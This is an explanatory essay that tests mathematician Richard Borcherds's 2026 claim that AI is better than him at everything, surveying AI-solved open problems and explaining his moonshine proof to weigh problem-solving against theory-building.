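# Richard Borcherds's claim that AI is better than him at everything

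## What Borcherds said, and who he is

Richard Borcherds is a British mathematician and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1998 he won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medal goes every four years to at most four researchers under 40, and 68 people have received it, according to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026). In a podcast released in early November 2026, Borcherds said that AI was already better than him at everything. He mentioned research and teaching in particular, and said he saw no reason for anyone to employ him.

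Other mathematicians had made gloomy forecasts before Borcherds. Jacob Tsimerman, who received his own Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI, told a reporter for Understanding AI that he expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at mathematicians' work "very shortly" (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). Borcherds's claim is easier to test because it is about himself and the present rather than the future of the profession.

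### The podcast and the claims

The fullest account of the conversation is in German, in the Austrian newspaper Krone. Krone gives the month and describes the interview as long, but doesn't name the podcast or the host, or include the questions. The missing questions matter a little, because a sentence that answers "what can AI do better than you?" makes a more precise claim than the same sentence in answer to "how do you feel about all this?" Krone's quotations are presumably translated from English, so the list below gives their sense rather than Borcherds's exact words.

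- AI is already better than he is at everything.
- It is better at research.
- It is better at teaching.
- As far as he can judge, there is no reason to employ him.
- There are still things he does better than AI, though he doubts this will last very long.
- There were always some number n of people better at mathematics than he was. Now there are n plus one, and he doesn't see what is so bad about that.
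- This is the biggest event there has ever been in mathematics.
- AI is still weak at developing entirely new mathematical theories.

Borcherds said that a few years ago AI was mostly good for amusement, producing mathematics that looked convincing but turned out to be complete nonsense. Since the summer of 2026, he said, it has gone from the level of a mediocre student to that of the best mathematicians in the world. He found it a little unsettling to have spent his life training hard at something that a machine now does better.

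Borcherds has made some similar remarks in English. In the autumn, explaining to the press why he had stopped marking homework for correctness, he said that AI "rarely makes obvious mistakes" any more. He compared the change to the arrival of looms and motor cars, then added, "This is the first time anything like this has happened in mathematics." Mint quotes both remarks in *US Berkeley prof. stops grading students' homework over AI use*, and they make Krone's version of his views on the pace and size of the change easy to believe.

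The remark about new theories is less well sourced. Krone paraphrases it near the end of the article, which also draws on an interview Borcherds gave in October to Berkeley's student newspaper, the *Daily Californian*. Krone does not make clear which conversation the remark comes from. This matters because the remark limits the claim more than anything else on the list.

### Everything, except some things

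Taken literally, Borcherds's claim that AI is better than him at everything contradicts his own statement that there is something he does better. Mathematicians learn very early that one counterexample disproves a claim about everything, so presumably he didn't mean his own claim literally.

Borcherds may have been speaking loosely and meant nearly everything. Krone's reporter introduces the claim with the words "in praktisch allem" (in practically everything), although the quotation that follows has "in allem" (in everything), without the qualifier. In a Mint column, *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*, Ravi Singh writes that Borcherds admits AI is better than him at "almost everything he does". Singh doesn't give a source, so he may be softening the same podcast remark or reporting another occasion. Borcherds also has a dry way of putting things, so it would be a mistake to read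 him too literally. He told reporters he will be "very relieved" if harder homework marking turns out to be AI's worst effect on society, a line repeated in The Standard's *Berkeley maths don revamps grading over rampant AI cheating*.

"Everything" could also mean only the work a university pays him for. Krone's quotation goes directly from "everything" to research, then teaching, then his employment, and research and teaching are most of a professor's job. On this reading, the things he still does better than AI are either outside the job or too small a part of it to justify a salary.

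A related possibility is that Borcherds was comparing himself with AI at research overall, rather than at each part of it. Research involves choosing a question, inventing concepts for it, trying methods, finding a proof, checking it and explaining it. AI could be behind him at inventing concepts and still ahead overall, just as a decathlete can lose the javelin and win the decathlon. But research has no points table, so someone who counts theorems will get a different winner from someone who cares mostly about new concepts. We can't tell from Krone's account which weights Borcherds was using.

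Finally, Borcherds expects his remaining advantages to disappear soon, so he may already treat them as gone. A department deciding whether to hire somebody for twenty years could sensibly do the same, but it's the wrong way to judge what AI was better at in November 2026.

The second and third of these fit his words best, and they can reasonably be combined. Together they mean that AI does a mathematics professor's job better overall than Borcherds does, with some exceptions. That is still a very strong claim, but unlike the literal one, it is consistent with the rest of what he said.

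"Weak at new theories" describes AI on its own, while "things I still do better" compares it with Borcherds, so the two needn't refer to the same thing. Most working mathematicians never create a theory that others take up, so AI could be weak at this and still be no worse than most of the profession. It would be worse than Borcherds if he is unusually good at it.

### Which Borcherds

Borcherds took his doctorate at Cambridge under John Conway and won the Fields Medal for work on the Monster group and infinite-dimensional algebras. A group is, roughly, the complete collection of an object's symmetries. Finite groups are built from basic blocks, much as whole numbers are built from primes. All but 26 of these blocks fall into regular families, and the Monster is the largest of the 26, with about 8 × 10^53 elements. Borcherds defined new kinds of algebra and used them to prove the "moonshine"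 conjecture, which connects the Monster to a part of number theory that had seemed unrelated.

The one limit on AI that Krone attributes to Borcherds applies to the kind of work Borcherds is famous for. If "better at research" means better than him at that work, his own exception may be enough to refute the claim.

But Borcherds won the medal 28 years ago and is now in his sixties. "Better than me" could mean better than he is at present, in an ordinary working week, which is a much lower standard than his work of the 1980s and 1990s. His n-plus-one remark also suggests this reading. He never considered himself the best mathematician around, and he talks about AI as one more addition to the people who are better than him.

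Borcherds has an unusual amount of his own teaching to compare with AI's. He posts entire lecture courses on YouTube for free, and people who have never been to Berkeley learn algebra and number theory from them. He has also given long interviews for a general audience. In one of them, Theories of Everything's *richard borcherds the monster group and monstrous moonshine*, he talks about his mathematics with the host, Curt Jaimungal. That interview is earlier than the November podcast and separate from it.

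### Which AI

The other side of the comparison is no better defined, and pinning it down takes a few terms.

A *model* is a trained AI system. The models discussed here are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, which produce text, computer code and mathematical proofs. Borcherds's students do their homework with publicly available models. An *internal model* is one that a company uses but has not released.

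A *conjecture* is a mathematical statement that people think is true but have not proved. An *open problem* is any question mathematicians have posed but not settled, so an unproved conjecture is an open problem that either a proof or a disproof would settle. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. Understanding AI reports both events and adds that leading models had trouble with arithmetic three years earlier.

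Then in October OpenAI released more than 700 papers with solutions or progress on 372 families of open problems, according to Mint. Borcherds was probably referring to these when he said on the podcast that several hundred important problems had suddenly been solved, although the figure of 372 includes progress as well as solutions. The most famous result of the autumn came too late to influence him. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

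OpenAI announced in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It used enormous computing resources and a very large number of *agents*, which are models that work on a task by themselves over many steps, alone or alongside copies of themselves. June Huh, a Princeton mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2022, draws attention to the scale of this effort in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fields Medalist June Huh questions AI’s ability to formulate mathematics’ next big*. The scale matters for Borcherds's claim because "AI is better than me at research" could be about a chatbot that he opens in a browser, or about a company with unreleased models and a huge budget for running them. Both claims might be true, but the Navier–Stokes result is direct evidence only for the one about the company. For teaching, the model that matters is the one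 a student can use.

The last term is *Lean*, a computer language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof so that a program checks every step, including those an author would normally skip as obvious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explains the idea in WDIY's radio programme *Will Computers Prove Math Theorems?* (2026), and argues that much of modern mathematics is only "mostly right". Mathematicians are now rebuilding the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Lean matters for comparing AI with people because it can check a model's proof without relying on an expert to spot every error. This mostly removes the old worry about convincing nonsense, which Borcherds remembers, once somebody has confirmed that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one, though a correct proof can still be dull or impossible for anyone to follow.

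### The questions inside the claim

"Better at research" covers at least two abilities. One is *problem-solving*, or settling a question that somebody has already stated. The other is *theory-building*, or creating the definitions, concepts and questions that lead to new mathematics. Huh distinguishes a "new result" from a "new direction of thought" in much the same way, and he counts the Navier–Stokes solution as a result because it followed an existing line of inquiry. Does AI solve open problems better than a leading mathematician? And is it weak at building theories, as Borcherds reportedly thinks, or has nobody tested this properly yet?

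Some mathematicians would object that the purpose of research is for people to understand something, not to exercise either ability. This raises the question of whether producing a proof, even a computer-checked one, amounts to understanding it, and whether anyone needs to understand it.

The claim that AI is better than Borcherds at teaching needs separate evidence, because a model that answers every homework problem correctly may or may not help students learn. His lectures also set a fairly high standard.

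Borcherds infers directly from being worse at a job that there is no reason to hold it, an inference economists have known for two centuries can fail. But he doesn't seem to think that mathematics itself loses its point. According to Mint, he compares it to chess, which people still play and study long after computers overtook them.

Borcherds thinks he will soon lose his last advantages over AI, and in October he said human mathematicians in general had only a few more years. The remaining questions are whether these predictions are right and how far anyone should rely on one mathematician's judgement, even that of a Fields Medalist.

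## Whether AI solves open problems better than a leading mathematician

Solving an open problem can mean proving a conjecture, finding a counterexample to it, or giving an exact value where people had only bounds. Borcherds's most famous result is of the first kind. In 1992 he proved the moonshine conjecture, which John Conway and Simon Norton had stated in 1979.

At the start of 2026, the claim that AI was better than Borcherds at solving open problems would have seemed odd. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, put the January models at "about the level of a contest problem". Alberto (2026), who quotes Litt in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks AI was then better at mathematics than students and worse than professors. Nearly all the evidence for this part of Borcherds's claim comes from the six months before he made it.

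### What AI had solved, and when

These were the main results by early November, when the podcast came out:

- **20 May.** An internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946.
- **10 July.** GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that day, proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Take any network in which no single link holds two parts together. The conjecture says you can choose closed loops in it so that every link lies on exactly two of them. Mathematicians had struggled with it for more than half a century, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Alberto adds that the prompt told the model to spend at least eight hours on it, and that it came back with a proof after one.
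- **20 July.** Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which said, roughly, that if you can undo a polynomial formula near every point then you can undo it everywhere. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had found the example by brute force.
- **1 August.** OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. At the company's public prices, the computing needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000.
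- **8 September.** OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.
- **6 October.** OpenAI released the collection of more than 700 papers.
- **26 October.** OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof checked in Lean. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the puzzle of setting many true-or-false switches so that a long list of three-part conditions all hold. It said that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days, according to Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

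Several of the most famous results came after the podcast:

- **20 November.** Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
- **23 November.** Anthropic published a proof, credited to Claude, that VP and VNP are different. This is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, and Leslie Valiant conjectured it in 1979. It says that some polynomials with short descriptions take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. The paper has seventy pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to therandomarchivist, in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*.
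- **24 November.** OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Half of this was already public when Borcherds spoke, because the October collection contains the fast method. The November paper proves that no method can do better.
- **4 December.** An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if you allow creases but can't match it smoothly, as GeekRadar (December 2026) explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

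The second list can't explain why Borcherds made his claim, but it is relevant to whether he was right, because companies announce results some time after their models find them. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) dates the discovery of the key algorithm by Anthropic's model to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI announced the same refutation. So models that existed in early November may well have been capable of some of the later proofs.

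### Points one unit apart

If you put n points anywhere on a flat sheet, what is the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart?

If you put n points in a row, one unit apart, you get n − 1 pairs at distance one. A square grid gives about 2n, since almost every point has four neighbours and each pair contains two points. In 1946 Paul Erdős noticed that you can get more pairs by choosing a different distance on the same grid. On a grid of whole-number points, you can reach eight others from one point at a distance of √5 (one step across and two up, two across and one up, and so on in each direction). At a distance of √65 you can reach sixteen, because 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. You then shrink the grid until the chosen distance equals one. Bigger grids have room for distances that work in more directions, so the number of pairs per point keeps rising slowly.

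It grows very slowly, though. The total is about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, and the C/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that nobody could do essentially better, so the exponent would always approach 1 for large n. Most people in the field believed him. The best proven upper bound was n^(4/3), from 1984, so much larger totals had not been ruled out.

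The OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026). This gain is tiny at any size you could draw, since n^0.014 is only about 1.5 even when n is a trillion. It still disproves the conjecture because a fixed extra power eventually exceeds one that shrinks toward zero as n grows.

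The model found its arrangements by generalising the grid. You can treat the points of a square grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists study many larger systems of this sort, some with far more symmetry, which gives more ways for two points to be one unit apart. The model used a well-developed part of their theory to show that systems with enough symmetry exist. Specialists knew the theory, but its use in a question about points in the plane surprised them.

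The problem does not seem to have been neglected. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. So in this case a model did better than a whole field of capable people had in nearly eighty years. Its advantage may have been breadth rather than depth, since few people who study points in the plane also know this area of number theory. Borcherds, who teaches number theory, would presumably recognise the tools, but recognising them afterwards is much easier than thinking of using them.

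### A fluid that blows up

If you know the velocity of a fluid at every point now, the Navier–Stokes equations determine how it changes. A flow that starts out smooth, with no sudden jumps, might stay smooth forever, or the speed somewhere in the fluid might grow without limit within a finite time, which mathematicians call *blowup*. Viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey thicker than water, tends to smooth a flow out, and the hard question was whether it always prevents blowup.

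The OpenAI system described a vortex that spirals in towards a point while stretching along its axis, faster and faster. The total energy stays finite because the fast-moving part contains less and less fluid. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that several terms in the Navier-Stokes equations become enormous near the end but cancel, leaving only a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. Nobody expects real water to behave this way. The equations treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules, so blowup shows where they would stop describing water well.

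The outside force is a real qualification. The official statement of the problem allows one, but many mathematicians wanted to know how a fluid behaves without it. Terence Tao (November 2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force.

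According to Mint, the mathematician Alain Connes said in 2000 that the seven Millennium Prize problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". OpenAI needed 88 hours and about 10,000 agents for one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent some 50 hours on a related problem. The 10,000 then exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that models write in. Another model took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

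If all 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, they worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. An agent could get more or less done in an hour than a mathematician, but "AI solved it in 88 hours" still makes the effort sound much smaller than it was.

Credit is also disputed. OpenAI stepped up its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem. Buckmaster has suggested that the model drew on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Even if the denial is right, a rumour of success is useful evidence that a type of problem can now be solved. Mathematicians rarely get such encouragement about a problem that has been open for decades.

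### Several hundred problems at once

Checking Borcherds's remark about several hundred important problems against the October release requires knowing the size of the release, for which the press has given at least four different numbers.

- About 4,000 is the number of problems that OpenAI gave the model.
- 722 is the number of manuscripts, meaning separate documents. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, which left 719, and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).
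- 372 is the number of "families". A family can hold a main result together with supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains.
- 377 is the number of new results in The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs*, presumably because a few families have more than one.

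Borcherds's remark can be compared with OpenAI's 372 groups of math results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts all of them as solutions, but OpenAI claimed only solutions "or significant progress", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

Partial progress on one problem can be worth more than a solution to another. The most celebrated paper in the collection concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part exactly 1/2. In October the model proved a weaker result, that none has real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out a strip of fixed width, because the region excluded by earlier results got thinner the further up you went. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields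 Medal," Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote in a post quoted by Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

It is unclear exactly how many of the 372 are full solutions. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI's outside advisory group of mathematicians, which did not endorse the papers, described the batch as including solutions to "hundreds" of open questions. The count of results checked in Lean is firmer but smaller. At release, 127 results had computer-checked proofs, and the share of main results with a Lean version later reached about 42%. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs.

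It is harder to check whether the problems are "important". *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites a ranking of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, 90 of which the release dealt with. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) picks out about a dozen of the results closest to his own work, and he thinks any one of them could have been the result of the year in some area. They include the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for a whole range of problems, even a slightly better approximate answer than the known methods give is out of practical reach.

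Borcherds's remark is therefore mostly right, though slightly exaggerated. "Several hundred" is accurate for problems overall, but probably too high for important problems that were fully solved. About a hundred would be a safer estimate for those, which is still surprisingly many for a single evening.

### One man against what?

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI got most of the October results from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most powerful version of its public chatbot. Borcherds's "n plus one" seems to fit these results better than it fit Navier–Stokes, for which n plus 10,000 would have seemed closer.

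If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, 4,000 problems at three hours each would come to 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work. That is equivalent to a single colleague spending six years on other people's open problems and producing 372 families of results, from number theory to statistical physics. No mathematician has ever matched that in six years. Borcherds plainly loses on speed and on the number of open problems settled, whether he is compared with one agent or many.

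However, OpenAI had not released the model that outperforms him when he spoke, so nobody outside the company could test it on a new problem. The evidence about public models was thinner at that point, but not weak. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports Meta's statement that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. Those mathematicians were co-authors, so it's hard to separate their contributions from the model's. The gap in evidence narrowed after the podcast. By 26 November, a sixteen-year-old working with the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra had a catalogue of 168 proofs, counterexamples and partial solutions, and Lean had confirmed the stated results of 87 of them.

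The model's success rate can't be reliably calculated from the published figures. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but that counts some families that contain only partial results, which inflates the rate. It may also leave out problems the model solved, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. The company hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, so we can't tell whether it fails at random or always on the same kind of problem.

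Alberto quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying after the August release that the company had tried other major problems without success, apparently including Millennium problems. It solved one of those about five weeks later. A list of what AI can't solve goes out of date quickly, which may be part of why Borcherds doesn't expect his remaining advantages to last.

Open problems are also an unfair test for people. A problem is open only because every human who tried it has failed, so humans start with a score of zero on any list of open problems. The theorems that mathematicians proved last year aren't on the list. A fairer test would use problems that someone chose in advance, without knowing who would do well on them.

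The FrontierMath benchmark, run by the research group Epoch AI, comes closer to this. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level questions whose writers already know the answers. The best model scored about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models find it so easy that their scores no longer tell them apart.

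That is a very high success rate on a fixed list of questions, but there is no score for Borcherds to compare it with. He would probably do badly, because the questions come from many specialities and nobody knows them all, but that is a guess. The early tests were better in this respect. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago OpenAI gave the same grade-school problems to a model and to a group of children aged nine to twelve. The children scored 60% and the model scored 55%.

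Tier 4 also tests only answers, not proofs. In February, the First Proof challenge set ten research problems that required complete proofs and that their authors had already solved. At least a couple had been open for years before that, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Such a set compares people and models fairly, since people are known to be able to solve every problem in it. But it is very small, and no newer set of this kind has received nearly as much attention as the October release.

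### Breadth and depth

The models' advantage might come from breadth of knowledge. They have read very widely, so they can apply a tool from one field to a problem in another where no human had thought to try it, as in the unit distance problem. If so, they should not yet beat specialists in their own fields.

The October release was bad news for some specialists. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. The model proved it with a construction that she found bizarre and that looked nothing like the approach she considers natural. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* reports that the model also proved a conjecture about networks on which Jake Boggan had spent 24 years. These cases come close to contests between one person and one machine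 on the same problem, with the person having a head start of many years.

Borcherds's own territory did not escape either. The quantum physicist Isaac Kim, in a list of favourites that thezvi reproduces, includes a result about how certain vertex operator algebras generate "conformal nets", which are another way of describing the same kind of quantum physics. Vertex operator algebras are a refinement of the vertex algebras that Borcherds himself introduced in 1986. So the model has solved an open problem about objects that he invented. (Inventing them is another matter.)

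Litt makes a good argument for the human side. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, from early 2026, he says that some mathematicians far better than he is haven't proved the theorems he proves, and probably couldn't in the same time, because they think differently. Mathematicians vary a great deal, while the handful of strong models vary much less and tend to solve the same problems as one another. If that is still true, a model can be a better problem-solver than Borcherds overall and still miss some problems that he would solve.

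The argument is plausible and fits his remark that there are still things he does better, but it concerns models from about ten months ago. Moshkovitz's complaint that the new proof looked like "alien craziness" suggests that the October model found at least some ideas far from the usual ones. Scientific American also reported that two of the ten August results used ideas from the recent literature without proper credit, so the models can follow human lines of thought when that helps.

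Mathematicians' taste in problems complicates the comparison. In July, before Navier–Stokes and the October release, Peter Woit of Columbia University wrote in *Requiem for a Field?* that he hadn't yet seen AI agents do anything new and important that he would care about, though he allowed that it might be a matter of time. Instead of working through a list of 4,000 problems, a mathematician normally picks one, partly because he suspects that he is the right person for it, and he may change the question halfway through when a better one turns up. Nobody has given Borcherds and a model the same few months to work on problems that he picked himself. He would have his best chance under those conditions, but he would probably still lose.

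## Building new theories, the exception he makes

People had already stated the open problems that AI solved in 2026 and defined the terms in them. Theory-building means developing such questions and definitions. In his 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao called theory-building "a complementary activity of at least equal significance" to problem-solving.

Fifth-degree equations show the difference. By 1824 Niels Abel had proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves them. Some can still be solved with arithmetic and roots, but Abel's proof didn't explain which. Évariste Galois attached a group to each equation, made up of certain ways of shuffling its solutions, and showed that the group's structure determines whether the equation can be solved this way. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various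 mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, describes the result as a new kind of object rather than a new technique. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, adds that people have more or less forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

Galois was also answering a question, so one piece of work can both solve a problem and build a theory. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask what people still use once they have the answer.

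### Two sums that shouldn't have worked

The conjecture that made Borcherds famous began with a sum:

196884 = 196883 + 1

The number on the left comes from number theory. The j-function is a function with an enormous amount of symmetry, and you can write it as an endless series in a variable q:

j(q) = 1/q + 744 + 196884q + 21493760q² + 864299970q³ + …

So 196884 is a coefficient, the number in front of q.

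The numbers on the right are the sizes of representations of the Monster group. A *representation* of a group is a way for its elements to act on a space, as rotations and reflections do, and the representation's size is the number of dimensions of that space. Every group has a one-dimensional representation in which nothing moves. The Monster's next smallest basic representation has 196,883 dimensions, and the one after that has 21,296,876.

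Large numbers land next to each other by accident all the time, so one such sum might mean nothing. But the next coefficient works as well:

21493760 = 21296876 + 196883 + 1

This suggested that there was an infinite-dimensional space, divided into layers, with the Monster acting on every layer and the coefficients of j giving the layers' dimensions. That condition alone is too easy to satisfy, because any group can act on any space by leaving every point fixed. The 196,884-dimensional layer could then simply be 196,884 one-dimensional pieces, with the Monster doing nothing to any of them.

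The real test uses individual elements of the Monster. For an element g, you replace the size of each layer with the *trace* of g on it, which roughly measures how much g leaves in place. This gives a series for each g. The identity element leaves everything in place, so its series is j without the 744. For one element whose second application undoes the first, the series begins 1/q + 4372q + 96256q². The coefficient 4372 is again 4371 + 1, where 4371 is the trace of that element on the 196,883-dimensional space.

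John Conway and Simon Norton conjectured in 1979 that every one of these series is a function of the same special type as j. Each such function has its own large set of symmetries, and you can write every other function with those symmetries in terms of it. They also listed the function they expected for each element. The list made the conjecture precise, but the conjecture didn't explain why a group of symmetries should have anything to do with number theory.

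### What Borcherds had to invent

The proof first needed the space, called the *moonshine module*, which Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman built. The Monster acts on its layers, which have the right sizes. Their construction answered a question people had already asked. *Borcherds' proof of the Conway-Norton conjecture* (Jurisich, 2009) explains that mathematicians still had to show that the series for every element of the Monster, not only the identity, matched the function on Conway and Norton's list.

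Borcherds defined *vertex algebras* in a 1986 paper, which the references in *Generalized Moonshine IV* (2012) list as four journal pages long. An ordinary algebra has one multiplication, but in a vertex algebra any two elements have infinitely many products, one for each integer, and a family of identities relates these products. String theorists had been working with formulas of this kind, and Borcherds found the rules behind them. The moonshine module is a vertex algebra with the Monster as its group of symmetries. Nobody had asked for this definition, and vertex algebras are a new kind of object in the sense that Galois's groups were.

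He planned to use a Lie algebra in the proof. A Lie algebra describes infinitely small symmetries, such as tiny rotations, and how much the order in which you carry them out matters. Lie algebras appealed to him because many have a *denominator identity*, a formula that sets an infinite product equal to a sum and so gives a lot of information about the numbers in it.

It took him several attempts to find the right Lie algebra. In 1984 he wrote a paper with Conway and two others called *A Monster Lie algebra?*, but the algebra it proposed turned out not to be the right one. *Monstrous moonshine and the classification of CFT* describes how one failed candidate led him to a second, now known as the fake Monster Lie algebra, which was also inadequate but led directly to the right one.

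These algebras did not fit the existing definition of a Kac–Moody algebra, an infinite-dimensional Lie algebra built from a table of numbers, so Borcherds widened the definition. The main change, as *Eisenstein series and automorphic representations* (2015) explains, was to allow building blocks called imaginary simple roots, whose squared length is zero or negative. The wider class is now called generalized Kac–Moody algebras, or Borcherds algebras. This was theory-building too, although here the unsolved problem motivated it.

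To make the true Monster Lie algebra, Borcherds combined the moonshine module with a small two-dimensional lattice. The result splits into pieces labelled by pairs of whole numbers (m, n). By the no-ghost theorem from string theory, each piece except the one at (0, 0) is a copy of layer mn of the moonshine module. Each of these pieces therefore has c(mn) dimensions, where c(k) is the coefficient of q to the power k in the j-function.

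The denominator identity of this algebra is

j(p) − j(q) = (1/p) × the product of all the factors (1 − p^m q^n)^c(mn)

where m runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, n runs over all whole numbers, and c(0) counts as zero. The left side has no terms that mix p and q. Multiplying out the right side produces a vast number of mixed terms, so they must all cancel, and every cancellation gives an equation between coefficients. One of them is

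c(4) = c(3) + c(1) × (c(1) − 1) / 2

You can check this with a calculator. The right side is 864299970 + 19381556286 = 20245856256, which is the coefficient of q⁴ in the j-function.

Borcherds then worked out a twisted version of the identity for each element g of the Monster. This gave equations for the coefficients of g's series, the "replication formulas" that Conway and Norton had conjectured, as *Symmetries of Borcherds algebras* (2026) notes. The functions on Conway and Norton's list obey the same equations. These equations determine all the later coefficients from a handful of early ones, so Borcherds only had to check that the early ones agreed. He published the proof in 1992.

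The last comparison and the construction of the moonshine module were problem-solving. The denominator identity extended a formula already known for other algebras. Vertex algebras and generalized Kac–Moody algebras were new theory, and both have been useful well beyond the conjecture. Scott Carnahan later built a family of Borcherds algebras to prove Norton's much broader "generalised moonshine" conjecture. *The Work of R.E. Borcherds* also credits the theory with striking product formulas in number theory and results about certain complex surfaces.

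Proving the moonshine conjecture took more than one kind of skill. An AI that matched Borcherds at the last step but could not reach the middle ones would not have proved it, at least not by this route.

### The case that AI can't do this yet

In Krone's paraphrase, Borcherds finds AI weak at developing entirely new theories independently ("eigenständig"). His exception therefore applies to AI working without a mathematician to guide it.

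Several people had said something similar before him. In March 2026 the mathematician Emily Riehl said on Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* that nobody had seen AI come up with problem statements or "new mathematical universes to explore". But on the same programme Daniel Litt could think of only about three of Paul Erdős's problems that AI had solved entirely by itself. AI was doing very little research of any kind that spring, so the absence of new theories then is almost no evidence about what it could do in November.

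A little later, after an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, John Baez wrote in the introduction to Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026) that language models had not shown much ability to invent theories. He thought it would be jumping to conclusions to assume either that AI would soon overtake people at this or that it wouldn't.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, gave a more specific reason for doubt in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state, but its proof connects two huge bodies of ideas, one about elliptic curves and the other about modular forms. Sanderson compares them to mountains that people had to build before anyone could ask the question that connects them. He expects models to be good at finding connections between existing mountains because they know many fields deeply, but he regards building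 a new one as a different skill.

Sanderson was discussing what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might look like before anyone had one. The proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November could test his distinction between connecting existing ideas and introducing a large body of new ones. But the proof is roughly 250,000 pages long, according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, so it may be a while before anyone knows which it does.

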